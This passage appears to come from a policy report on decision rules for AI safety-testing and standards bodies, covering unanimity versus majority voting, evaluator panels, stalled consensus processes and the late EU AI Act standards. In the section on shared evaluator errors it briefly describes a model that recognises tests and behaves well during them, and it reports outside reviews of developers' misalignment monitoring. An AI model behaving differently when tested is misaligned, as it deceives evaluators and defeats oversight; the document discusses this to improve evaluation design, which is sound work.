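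The four-of-five rule gives developers less reason to comply than a simple majority does. An outvoted developer still saves 6 by defecting but has less future cooperation to lose. In Maggi and Morelli's model, a rule between majority and unanimity therefore never helps with compliance.

Frequent decisions make majority rule easier to sustain. Suppose a benefit a year from now is worth 80 per cent of the same benefit today. If votes are quarterly, a benefit from the next vote is worth about 95 per cent of the same benefit now, well above the minimum. If votes are five years apart, it is worth only 33 per cent. The quarterly revisions that Hassabis proposes for frontier tests would therefore favour majority voting, provided that each vote mattered about as much as the last.

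### Do frontier developers fit the model?

The effect of a unanimity rule depends partly on who enforces the body's decisions. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no government to enforce its decisions. Unless its contracts provide penalties, an outvoted developer could ignore a decision or leave, much as in the model. If the body were federally overseen, a regulator could make outvoted developers comply. Gornet and Maxwell describe Europe's harmonised standards as close to compulsory for companies that want to stay competitive. Maggi and Morelli find that some form of majority rule is almost always best when there is outside enforcement.

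Even a private body could have some power over its members. If customers or insurers required its certificate, expulsion would be expensive, and an outvoted developer might comply to avoid it. The Authority has not started work, so there is no record yet of how its members respond to losing a vote.

The assumption that everyone must take part fits AI testing less well. Tests on three developers' models are still useful if two other developers refuse them. Maggi and Morelli extend their model to let willing members go ahead without the rest, but they assume that those who stay out receive little of the benefit. In AI, a developer that skipped the tests could release its model sooner and still benefit from the public trust that its competitors' tests had created. Developers that support testing might then be tempted to stay out too, and a unanimity rule would not stop them.

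The argument also does not justify a veto for every member. The veto is meant to secure compliance from those who have to carry out the decision, which on the twelve-seat board used earlier means the six developers. The civil society groups do not train models, so they have no compliance to withhold. Giving them a veto would need another justification, such as protecting the public.

A possible compromise is to use different rules for different questions. Maggi and Morelli find conditions under which unanimity is best for important decisions and majority rule for the rest, when the important ones have much higher stakes. A testing body could decide reporting formats by majority and require every developer's consent to a longer testing window. But the window would then stay close to the default, even though its length is the decision that most affects safety.

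Another option is to begin with unanimity and change later. Maggi and Morelli's model predicts that some organisations will switch to majority rule as they grow, and never the reverse. They cite ISO, which gave up unanimity in the 1970s. Scharpf was more doubtful, because members with a veto can use it to keep the veto. European governments accepted majority voting on many routine matters in 1986 but kept unanimity for the more important ones. The founders of an AI body could reduce this risk by writing the date of the change into the charter before any member has a veto.

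## Should a safety-test result need everyone's agreement?

Most safety-test results should not need unanimous agreement. Evaluators pool evidence about a fact, whereas members writing a standard bargain over their interests. If evaluators must all agree to call a model dangerous, they will miss many dangerous models, and if they must all agree to clear one, they will hold back many safe models. When evaluators share blind spots, unanimous clearance also protects the public much less than it seems to.

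The five members who argued over a testing window could compromise on 10 days because no length was the correct one. Whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus has a right answer, and compromise doesn't help find it. A body should therefore choose its rule for judging tests by how often the rule gives the wrong answer, and whether its errors tend to overstate or understate the danger. How much help is too much still depends on people's interests, and the body has to settle that before testing starts. Some US proposals would have one organisation set this limit and another run the tests.

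### Five evaluators and one model

In a hypothetical example, five evaluators test a model independently. Each flags a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and a safe one 20 per cent of the time. The chance that all five flag a dangerous model is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

| Flags needed to find danger | Dangerous models found | Safe models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five (unanimity to find danger) | 33% | 0.03% |
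| Four | 74% | 0.7% |
| Three | 94% | 6% |
| Two | 99.3% | 26% |
| One (unanimity to clear) | 99.97% | 67% |

Under a three-of-five rule, the panel is better than any single evaluator at both identifying dangerous models and clearing safe ones. Requiring unanimity makes it better at one of these tasks and worse at the other. Which one improves depends on whether a developer may release a model when the evaluators disagree, and a charter that requires only "unanimous agreement on results" does not specify this.

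The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If one model in ten is dangerous, requiring three flags is best when missing a dangerous model is between about 2 and 36 times as bad as holding back a safe one. Above 36 times, two flags should be enough, and above 576 times, one should. Requiring all five makes sense only if holding back a safe model is at least seven times as bad as missing a dangerous one, a judgment few supporters of safety testing would accept.

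### When evaluators share the same errors

Real evaluators are rarely independent of one another. They may use the same benchmark or have the same limited access to a model. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could fool all five evaluators. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

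Suppose that in half of all cases a shared flaw makes the five evaluators give the same answer, which is still right 80 per cent of the time. In the other half they are independent, as before.

| Flags needed to find danger | Dangerous models found | Safe models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 56% | 10% |
| Three | 87% | 13% |
| One | 90% | 44% |

Shared errors weaken unanimous clearance the most. It lets through 0.03 per cent of dangerous models when evaluators err independently, but 10 per cent when they sometimes make the same errors. If they always made the same errors, every rule would find 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20 per cent of safe ones, so the panel would be no better than one evaluator.

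Shared errors can also make complete agreement less convincing than a split. If one model in ten is dangerous, a model that all five evaluators clear has a 1.9 per cent chance of being dangerous. The chance is only 0.2 per cent for a model that four clear and one flags, because the disagreement rules out a shared error. *When Consensus Acquits* develops this argument for courts where someone may have bribed or pressured the judges. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that was supposed to acquit a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

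An AI testing body would be unwise to copy that rule, since evaluators can also agree because the evidence is overwhelming. It could publish the tally and each evaluator's method so that readers can decide how much weight to give the agreement.

### Why honest evaluators might not vote on their own results

The calculations so far assume that evaluators vote according to what their tests found. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), showed that a unanimity rule can give them a reason not to do so, even if they all want the right answer. The paper models jurors who each have some private evidence and vote without talking to one another. A juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so each juror should vote as if the others had done so.

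The same reasoning applies to the five independent evaluators. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, both mistakes are equally bad, and a finding of danger needs all five votes. An evaluator whose test finds nothing wrong can change the outcome only if the other four flag the model. Four flags against one clear result would mean a 98 per cent chance of danger, so that evaluator should flag the model too.

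But the others can reason in the same way, and if everyone flagged every AI model, a flag would carry no information. In equilibrium, where no evaluator can do better by changing strategy alone, an evaluator with a clear result flags the AI model 56 per cent of the time.

| Rule and behaviour | Dangerous models found | Safe models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five, votes follow test results | 33% | 0.03% |
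| Five of five, strategic votes | 63% | 11% |
| Three of five | 94% | 6% |

Strategic voting makes unanimity worse than majority rule on both counts. Under majority rule, no evaluator has a reason to vote against its own result, because its vote matters only when the other four are evenly split.

Under a unanimity rule, even a panel of several hundred evaluators would wrongly flag about 16 per cent of safe models and miss about 37 per cent of dangerous ones. Under rules that require a fixed share of votes short of unanimity, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the panel grows.

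The argument applies in reverse when clearing a model requires a unanimous vote. An evaluator who has found a danger may reason that four colleagues are unlikely to have all missed it, and so vote to clear. On the same assumptions, 11 per cent of dangerous models would then be cleared unanimously. Evaluators would have no reason to vote this way if they considered clearing a dangerous model at least 64 times as bad as blocking a safe one. A body that wants any one evaluator to be able to stop a release therefore needs evaluators who hold that view.

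### What juries do in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory on groups of three or six people. The experimenters varied whether a conviction needed a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether the group could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

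The groups' verdicts fit the theory less well, because groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the prediction. A few people who always vote on their own evidence could produce this result. If one of the five AI evaluators did so and the others kept to the strategy above, the panel would wrongly flag only 3 per cent of safe models, fewer than under majority rule. But it would also miss 45 per cent of dangerous ones, so the experiment is weak support for requiring unanimity to declare a model dangerous.

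*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* objects that the original model leaves out mistrials and communication between jurors. In many criminal courts, a jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and if it cannot agree, there may be a new trial. A juror who holds out therefore risks causing a retrial rather than freeing a guilty defendant, which makes it safer to vote honestly.

A testing body could adopt the same procedure and repeat the tests until all five evaluators agreed on a pass or a fail. If the evaluators were independent and voted according to their results, this would take three rounds on average and give the wrong answer about once in a thousand cases. But every round would have to produce new evidence, because rerunning a flawed benchmark would only repeat its errors. The charter would also have to specify whether the developer could release the model while testing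 continued.

Communication can make the voting rule almost irrelevant. If the five evaluators have the same aims and report their results honestly before voting, they all see the same tally and have no reason to disagree. But an evaluator with a stake in the release might withhold a worrying result. Feddersen says in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that a unanimity rule does not seem to improve discussion as well as some people had thought.

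### Grades without a vote

MLCommons, an engineering body that builds shared benchmarks, avoids voting on individual results by setting the pass marks in advance. Its AILuminate benchmark tests a model with a set of prompts and grades it on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), a model earns Excellent if at least 99.9 per cent of its answers are safe, and Poor if it gives harmful answers at least three times as often as a reference model. MLCommons based that reference on two small open-source models that did well on the test.

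The disagreements therefore come earlier, over what counts as harmful and where to set the thresholds. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes an open development process. Once the participants have fixed the thresholds, no company on a committee can vote down its own grade. The weakness is that every grade depends on the same set of prompts and the same scoring method, so an error in either affects every result.

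Members and vendors also had some influence over which results appeared. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the organisation chose vendors of wide public interest for the first version and worked with each to pick one advanced and one cheaper model. It also let sponsors choose whether to appear in the public results, so a sponsor that expected a poor grade could stay out. A grade covers only one fixed configuration, and the benchmark treats any change that affects how the system works as creating a different system. MLCommons' trademark terms allow others to use the AILuminate name only to refer accurately to the official results or the benchmark itself.

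### Joint tests without a joint verdict

Government institutes have tested models together without giving one another a veto. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024 with ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to CEPA, a Washington policy institute. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*).

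In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran common tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A third exercise, in July 2025, focused on how to test AI agents rather than on rating particular models. Comparing methods can reveal whether a result depends on the language of a prompt or the settings of a test, while a vote on the result would hide that dependence.

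Each institute can still publish alone. CEPA reports that the UK's AI Security Institute published a warning about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos within a week of getting access to it. But the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. Because the institutes make no binding decisions, they have less need for a decision rule.

Separate verdicts are more useful if outsiders can compare them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to interpret a result, assess its limits and, where feasible, replicate it. Such disclosure would also help readers tell whether five evaluators reached the same finding independently or just repeated one finding.

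### Who can stop publication

A developer that can block an evaluator's report has a veto over what the public learns, whatever rule the evaluators use among themselves. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it had found, and that this work should not count as an audit. The four companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could not block the joint report, but each could redact its own information or withdraw without public notice.

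In October 2026 METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

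METR and Anthropic would have agreed in a yes-or-no vote on whether the risk was low. Their reasons are more useful than that agreement for judging the next model, because an argument based on limited capabilities weakens as capabilities grow.

When a developer can veto a safety report, readers can infer more from the report's absence if they know that a review took place. Suppose half of a developer's models are dangerous, one evaluator with the accuracy assumed earlier reviews each model, and the developer blocks every unfavourable review. A reader who knows about the review but sees no report can infer an 80 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. If the developer had commissioned reviews of only half its models and nobody outside knew which, the reader could infer only a 60 per cent chance. Evaluators therefore need the right to say that a review exists, even when they cannot publish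 its contents.

Choosing among reviews has a similar effect. A developer that commissioned five independent reviews and published only a favourable one would have one to publish for 67 per cent of dangerous models, the same share that escapes when all five evaluators must agree that a model is dangerous.

Anthropic has since changed its terms for some evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto this team's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the withheld information. Evaluators with the most limited access, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, which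 worries some experts.

The right to redact can matter as much as a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which began under an earlier arrangement, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

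METR was still able to publish a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that such judgements cannot replace public evidence. Testing methods are still unsettled, so companies do not make structured claims that an auditor could simply verify. Redactions also make it harder to spot shared errors. If two evaluators have seen the same confidential material and reach the same conclusion, an outsider cannot tell whether to count them as two opinions or one.

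## When does a consensus body get stuck, and what gets it moving?

A consensus body can get stuck when its members want different standards and each waits for the others to give in, or when some members would rather have no standard. Waiting can settle the first kind of dispute, sometimes in favour of the better standard, but it won't persuade members who prefer no standard. Most remedies for delay don't work on those members either, unless the remedy changes what happens when talks fail.

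### Waiting for the other side to give in

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009; final version 2012) models a standards committee as a war of attrition, a contest that ends when one side gives up and in which delay hurts both sides. Two companies each propose a design, and each knows the quality of only its own. They cannot pay each other or combine the designs. Both prefer either design to no standard, but the winner gains more than the loser, perhaps because it holds patents on its design or already sells products that use it.

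A company with a strong design holds out longer because what it gets by winning depends on its own design, while what it gets by giving in depends on its rival's. If both companies follow the same strategy, the better design always wins, but agreement can be delayed. The delay grows with what Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest, v = (W − L)/L, where W and L are the winner's and the loser's shares of the standard's value. With no vested interest, the companies agree on the better design at once.

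Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the companies discount future benefits at a rate r of 10 per cent a year. In the model, a company with a design of quality q then holds out for (v/r) × ln(1/(1 − q²)) years. The table compares this contest with tossing a coin, with each result shown as a percentage of the value of choosing the better design immediately.

| Winner's gain relative to loser's | Average wait | Waiting until one side gives in | Immediate coin toss | Coin toss at the best moment |
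|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.1 years | 88% | 75% | 90% (after 17 months) |
| 2 times | 2.3 years | 80% | 75% | 86% (after 14 months) |
| 3 times | 4.5 years | 69% | 75% | 82% (after 10 months) |

Waiting is better than an immediate coin toss if the winner gains less than about 2.4 times as much as the loser. Waiting is most wasteful when both designs are good. For example, if the winner gains twice as much as the loser and the designs have qualities of 0.8 and 0.9, the companies take ten years to pick the slightly better one.

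The late coin toss works best because companies with weak designs have already given in by then. Farrell and Simcoe doubt that companies would accept an openly random decision, so they suggest giving a tie-breaking vote to a neutral member, who would not need to know which design is better. An agency that chooses on a fixed date would have a similar effect.

Small companies often need a standard sooner than large ones, so a long contest may favour the large companies' designs even when they are not better.

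The model's most important assumption for AI safety is that everyone prefers either proposal to no standard. A developer that would rather have no test loses nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to give in, and how long it resists is not evidence of how good the test is.

### What commercial interests did to the internet's standards

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) measured delays at the IETF, the internet standards body that works by rough consensus. It covers 3,521 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003, while the internet was becoming commercial. The share of participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent by 2001.

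A simple comparison over time might not separate the effects of commercial conflict from those of harder engineering. Simcoe therefore used the IETF's informational and experimental documents as a control. These go through the same publication process as standards, often in the same working group, but the IETF does not endorse them, so companies have much less reason to fight over them. Standards took an average of 774 days from first draft to final revision, compared with 595 days for the unendorsed documents.

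This gap was wider in working groups with more commercial participants. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to a standard's development, relative to the unendorsed documents, so the 30-point rise during the 1990s added about eight months. Estimates from other versions of this comparison ranged from 5.4 to 12.3 days per point. The effect was largest for applications and other technologies where companies were still competing to introduce new products.

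Standards with academic or non-profit authors were delayed by about another five months. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in return for agreement, since they could not trade patent licences or support on another standard. This estimate is less certain than the main result, because it falls to three months and loses statistical significance when standards are compared only with others from the same working group.

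The IETF study covers standards that help products work together, which most participants want in some form. Safety tests can keep a product off the market, so the same mix of members might well take longer to agree on them.

### Unanimity in the laboratory

Experiments can isolate the effect of the voting rule, which isn't possible with Simcoe's data. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three. In each round the computer picked one member's proposal, and if the group rejected it, the money shrank by 10 per cent. Half the decisions needed two votes and half needed all three.

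First-round proposals passed 87 per cent of the time under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity, partly because three people are less likely to agree than two. But individuals also refused more often under unanimity. When offered about 30 per cent of the money, roughly what they could expect from continuing, they refused 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent under majority rule. A person who refuses under majority rule may get nothing in the next round, whereas under unanimity the others cannot leave that person out.

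The same protection made the results fairer. Almost every proposal under unanimity gave each member at least 30 per cent of the money, while under majority rule, by the last ten periods, more than three quarters of proposals gave one member nothing. The delay cost little by comparison. If later rounds failed as often as the first, delay would cost a group about 4 per cent of the money under unanimity and 1.5 per cent under majority rule.

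A follow-up, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), found that larger groups took longer under both rules. Unanimity did no more harm in large groups than in small ones, although Buchanan and Tullock had predicted it would and Miller and Vanberg had expected the same.

Delay can also be useful. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2020), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, gave groups of three $24 to divide and let them chat first. In some sessions the amount had an even chance of being $96 in any later round, but each failed round also carried a 20 per cent risk of ending the game with nothing. In these sessions, groups shared an average of $56 under unanimity and $47 under majority rule. Majority-rule groups settled for the $24 in 38 per cent of games, compared with 9 per cent for unanimity groups, perhaps because members of majority-rule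 groups feared that a later deal would exclude them. When the amount stayed at $24, groups did about equally well under both rules.

The chat may explain why unanimity caused so little waste. Agranov and colleagues cite earlier work in which talking before the proposal removed most of the delay. But *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* found that when every second increased the risk of losing the deal, groups talked longer under unanimity.

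For an AI testing body, these results somewhat support waiting when better evidence is coming, such as a more reliable test for deception. They apply less to a developer that opposes testing, because the participants in these experiments could all gain from a deal and were dividing money, which is easy to split.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that asked websites not to follow a user across the web. US consumer groups proposed the idea in 2007, and staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supported it in 2010. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) then formed a working group of advertisers, browser makers, academics and privacy advocates, which first met in September 2011. Its leaders aimed to publish standards by mid-2012, according to Consumer Watchdog.

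The group had to define the signal a browser would send and what a website had to do on receiving it. Defining the signal was easier, and W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) reports that this text was substantially complete in 2013. The group stalled on the rules for websites, which threatened part of the advertising business.

At first the advertisers seemed willing. In February 2012 their main alliance, the Digital Advertising Alliance, promised to support browser signals within nine months (Schunter and Swire, 2013, *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision on What Base Text to Use*). That May, Microsoft announced that its next browser would turn the setting on by default, so advertisers faced signals from millions of people who had not chosen to send them. The group agreed in June that browsers should not turn it on by default, but the dispute had damaged the talks.

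*The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) draws on interviews with participants about what went wrong. Participants were unsure what counted as consensus. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher in the group, recalled the chairs saying early on that tracking companies, browser makers and user representatives all had to agree, which resembles a chamber majority. Later the group made some decisions by online vote. Members could also reopen old issues, and by March 2014 the list of issues had passed 240. After 105 conference calls, the group still had no settled definition of "tracking".

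Without an agreement, websites could keep tracking people even when their browsers sent a request not to be tracked. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, told Tene and Hughes that the industry's best strategy was therefore to stall. Mayer thought advertising groups sent so many representatives mainly to prevent decisions they disliked. W3C charged large companies more than $68,000 to take part. A company earning $1 million a month from the disputed tracking would recover that fee in about two days of delay.

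The industry was divided, though. Some companies told Tene and Hughes that they worried more about competitors using the standard against them than about the privacy advocates. Delay also hurt advertisers. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, points out that ad blocking rose dramatically while support for Do Not Track faded.

W3C kept renewing the group's charter, and in August 2015 the technical text became a Candidate Recommendation, one of the last stages before a full standard. But websites still did not have to honour the signal. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because, as Jia (2019) put it, "adoption has not proceeded". A better decision rule might have produced a text years earlier, but advertisers would still have been free to ignore it.

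### Facial recognition

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, announced talks on facial recognition in December 2013. It wanted companies and consumer advocates to write a voluntary code of conduct based on the White House's privacy principles. They met a dozen times over 16 months, according to the law firm Mintz (2015).

The main dispute was over when a company needs a person's permission. The advocates tried to find one concrete situation in which everyone would agree that permission was needed. They proposed the case of an unfamiliar company identifying a person on a public street by name, but could not get agreement even on that. In June 2015 nine advocates, from organisations including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, announced in a joint statement that they were leaving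 (EFF, 2015).

If the talks failed, no federal privacy rule would take effect, so companies could continue as before wherever state law allowed it. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America, one of the nine, said this was why the process could not work, since it left companies with no incentive to accept anything that might constrain their business (Grant, 2015, *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*).

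The resistance may have come more from trade associations than from their members. Alvaro Bedoya, another of the nine, told CIO that most leading companies already left facial recognition off unless customers opted in, while their associations argued for less than that. An association that needs all its members' support may end up defending the position of the least willing one, which can cause the same problem as a unanimity rule in a body that doesn't have one.

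The advocates' departure ended the stalemate because by leaving they gave up their power to block an agreement. One group told AFP that it still expected consensus on transparency, notice, data security and some user control, and a year later the remaining participants produced a set of recommendations without the advocates' endorsement. The Consumer Federation of America (2016) criticised the recommendations for giving businesses little guidance and individuals no real protection.

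### What can move a stalled body

The remedies below work differently depending on why the members disagree.

| Remedy | If members want different standards | If some members prefer none |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback vote | Settles the contest | Produces a standard that the losers may ignore |
| Deadline | Settles the contest if someone then decides | Rewards refusal, unless the default also changes |
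| Independent drafter | Reduces the number of competing texts | Leaves their reason for refusing in place |
| Published dissents | Let losers give way without endorsing the result | Record who may not comply |
| Optional modules | Postpone the choice | Let those members opt out |
| Regulator who acts if talks fail | Settles the contest on the regulator's terms | Removes the default they preferred |

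**Fallback votes.** The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body for food standards, seeks consensus but can decide by a simple majority of votes cast. For several years its members disagreed over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The United States allowed it, while the European Union, China and Russia did not. The UN's scientific advisers had proposed limits they considered safe for residues in meat, but opponents kept the Commission from adopting them.

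In July 2012 the Commission put the limits to a vote and adopted them by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions. The EU immediately said it would keep its ban. China and Russia kept theirs too, and in early 2013 Russia stopped importing American meat over the issue.

The vote still had some effect. World Trade Organization rules use Codex standards as a reference in disputes, so a country with a stricter limit may have to justify it scientifically. Taiwan adopted the Codex limit for beef within months. But the countries that had opposed the limit before the vote, including some of the largest meat markets, refused to follow it afterwards.

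The limits received 69 of the 136 votes cast, 22 short of the 91 that a two-thirds rule would have required. Under that rule, the Commission would have had no standard, but it would have avoided adopting one that nearly half the voters rejected. An AI body that adopted a standard by a narrow vote against the frontier developers would have the same problem, unless someone outside the body could make them comply.

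**Deadlines.** W3C first chartered the Do Not Track group until July 2012, then extended the charter repeatedly until 2019. Members had little reason to make concessions before a date they expected to move. Farrell and Simcoe similarly point out that if members set a deadline after which everyone gets nothing but can't commit to that outcome, they will just start talking again.

A deadline works better if it triggers a decision, such as a vote or a neutral member's choice, but the body may then stop before it has learned enough. In the earlier calculation, the best time for a coin toss was after 17 months if vested interests were weak and after 10 months if they were strong. A body seldom knows how strong those interests are. Removing procedural steps, as CEN and CENELEC have done for the late AI Act standards, saves time but does not settle disagreements.

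**Drafting by an independent chair.** In July 2013 the Do Not Track group had two competing texts, a June draft and a proposal from the advertisers. Its co-chairs, Matthias Schunter and Peter Swire, chose the June draft to work from and published their reasons. They wanted a standard that would significantly change companies' behaviour and that companies would adopt, but those aims conflict when companies like the default.

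The decision reduced the number of texts but did not lessen the opposition. Tene and Hughes report that participants on several sides questioned the chairs' authority to substitute their own judgement for the group's. The advertising alliance left that September. Swire had already resigned to join a presidential review of intelligence gathering.

A chair is in a stronger position if the charter lets it draft the text from the start. Tene and Hughes contrast Do Not Track with privacy talks in which a public authority wrote the text after hearing everyone. The NTIA's earlier talks on mobile apps produced a code in 2013 by working from the organiser's document, although it was unclear which companies would adopt it. Independent chairs also drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. However, members may feel less responsible for a text they did not write, and whoever appoints the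 chair gains influence over the text.

A stuck consensus body can get moving by printing objections alongside a standard, so that a member can let it pass without seeming to endorse it. The body can also publish a disputed text without endorsing it, as the IETF did with RFC 2582, a proposal for managing network congestion. Simcoe describes how the IETF released it as an experiment and later received the same ideas as a proposed standard. Engineers could try the method in the meantime.

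An AI body could publish an experimental test in the same way, and developers' results would show whether the objections were sound. But until the body endorsed the test, buyers and regulators would have no settled standard to require. Publishing objections alongside a standard can also weaken it, particularly if they come from the companies that are supposed to follow it. In the facial recognition talks, the advocates published their dissent in a joint statement as they left, so readers of the final recommendations could easily miss it.

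Members can agree on a common core and **leave disputed parts optional**. W3C eventually did this with Do Not Track. It changed the technical standard so that the signal could work with different sets of compliance rules, as IAPP explains, and put its own rules in a separate document. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) describes these rules as practices to which a website "may claim adherence".

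This removed the need to agree on what websites had to do, but users who switched on the setting could no longer know what it meant. Optional safety tests would have the same weakness. If tests for biological weapons risks were optional, the developers with the most worrying models would have the strongest reason to skip them. A body could reduce this problem by requiring each developer to publish a list of the tests it skipped.

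When members prefer the default to an agreement, the most direct remedy is **a regulator who acts if they fail to agree**. The FTC's support for Do Not Track in 2010 prompted browser makers to take the idea seriously, but the agency had no rule ready to impose if the talks failed. IDESG's *Do Not Track* records that in 2021 California told businesses to honour the Global Privacy Control, a newer browser signal that opts users out of the sale of their data. Where California's privacy law applied, companies that had been free to ignore the old signal now had a legal duty to respond to its successor.

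The threat is most useful when members know about it before they bargain. In the earlier testing-window example, a 30-day default decided the result under unanimity. A regulator that supplies such a default in effect sets the standard, so it needs the legal power and technical knowledge to choose well. The threat also gives members that want strict tests a reason to let the talks fail.

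## Why did the standards for Europe's AI Act run late?

The standards for the EU's AI Act ran late mainly because experts spent more than two years on drafts before any country could vote on them. By late 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the standards the European Commission wanted, and the EU had postponed the rules that depended on them. There is good public evidence for several causes of the delay, but the committee's minutes and drafts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many months each one added.

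### What the law needs from the committee

Most of the Act's detailed requirements concern high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. For example, providers of these systems must reduce risks to an acceptable level, but the Act leaves it to harmonised standards to specify what level is acceptable. The European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request.

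The European Commission checks each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that following a standard creates a presumption of compliance only after this citation. Most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a critical investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory. For those systems, a harmonised standard may be the most detailed test that anyone applies.

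Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is responsible for writing these standards. Individual experts write the drafts in its working groups, and national standards bodies vote on them. Commission officials attend as observers and comment on whether the drafts fit the law, but they cannot vote or decide the technical content. The Commission therefore could not enforce the deadlines it set for the committee.

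### From the request to the first standard

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act, with most high-risk rules due to apply from 2 August 2026 |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission amends its request and extends the deadline |
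| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, and the quality management draft goes out for public consultation |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk rules |
| July 2026 | The EU adopts the postponement, and CEN and CENELEC publish the quality management standard |
| October 2026 | The standard gains legal effect |

The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from JTC 21's secretariat, gives the second deadline as August 2026, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives it as August 2025. The later date is more plausible, because the earlier one would have given the committee only two months. Most of the standards have missed both dates.

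The published standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with only that part of the Act. The company must still show by its own means that it meets the requirements on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity, where the standards are unfinished.

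The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). This was ten weeks after most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Without the postponement, providers would have had to comply for those ten weeks without a cited standard.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the rules for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The law's preamble lists late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities among the reasons.

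### Where the time went

The public consultation on the quality management standard began 29 months after the Commission requested the standard. The consultation, revision, approval and publication then took less than nine months, so national ballots, including CEN's weighted vote, cannot explain most of the delay.

JTC 21's secretariat acknowledges that building consensus among so many interests took time. Its slides also mention the novelty of the subject and the number of experts who had never drafted a standard. The secretariat saw the work firsthand, but a committee that has missed a deadline has an interest in stressing how hard the task was. How much time consensus added can only be inferred, because JTC 21 has no comparison group like the one Simcoe used for the IETF.

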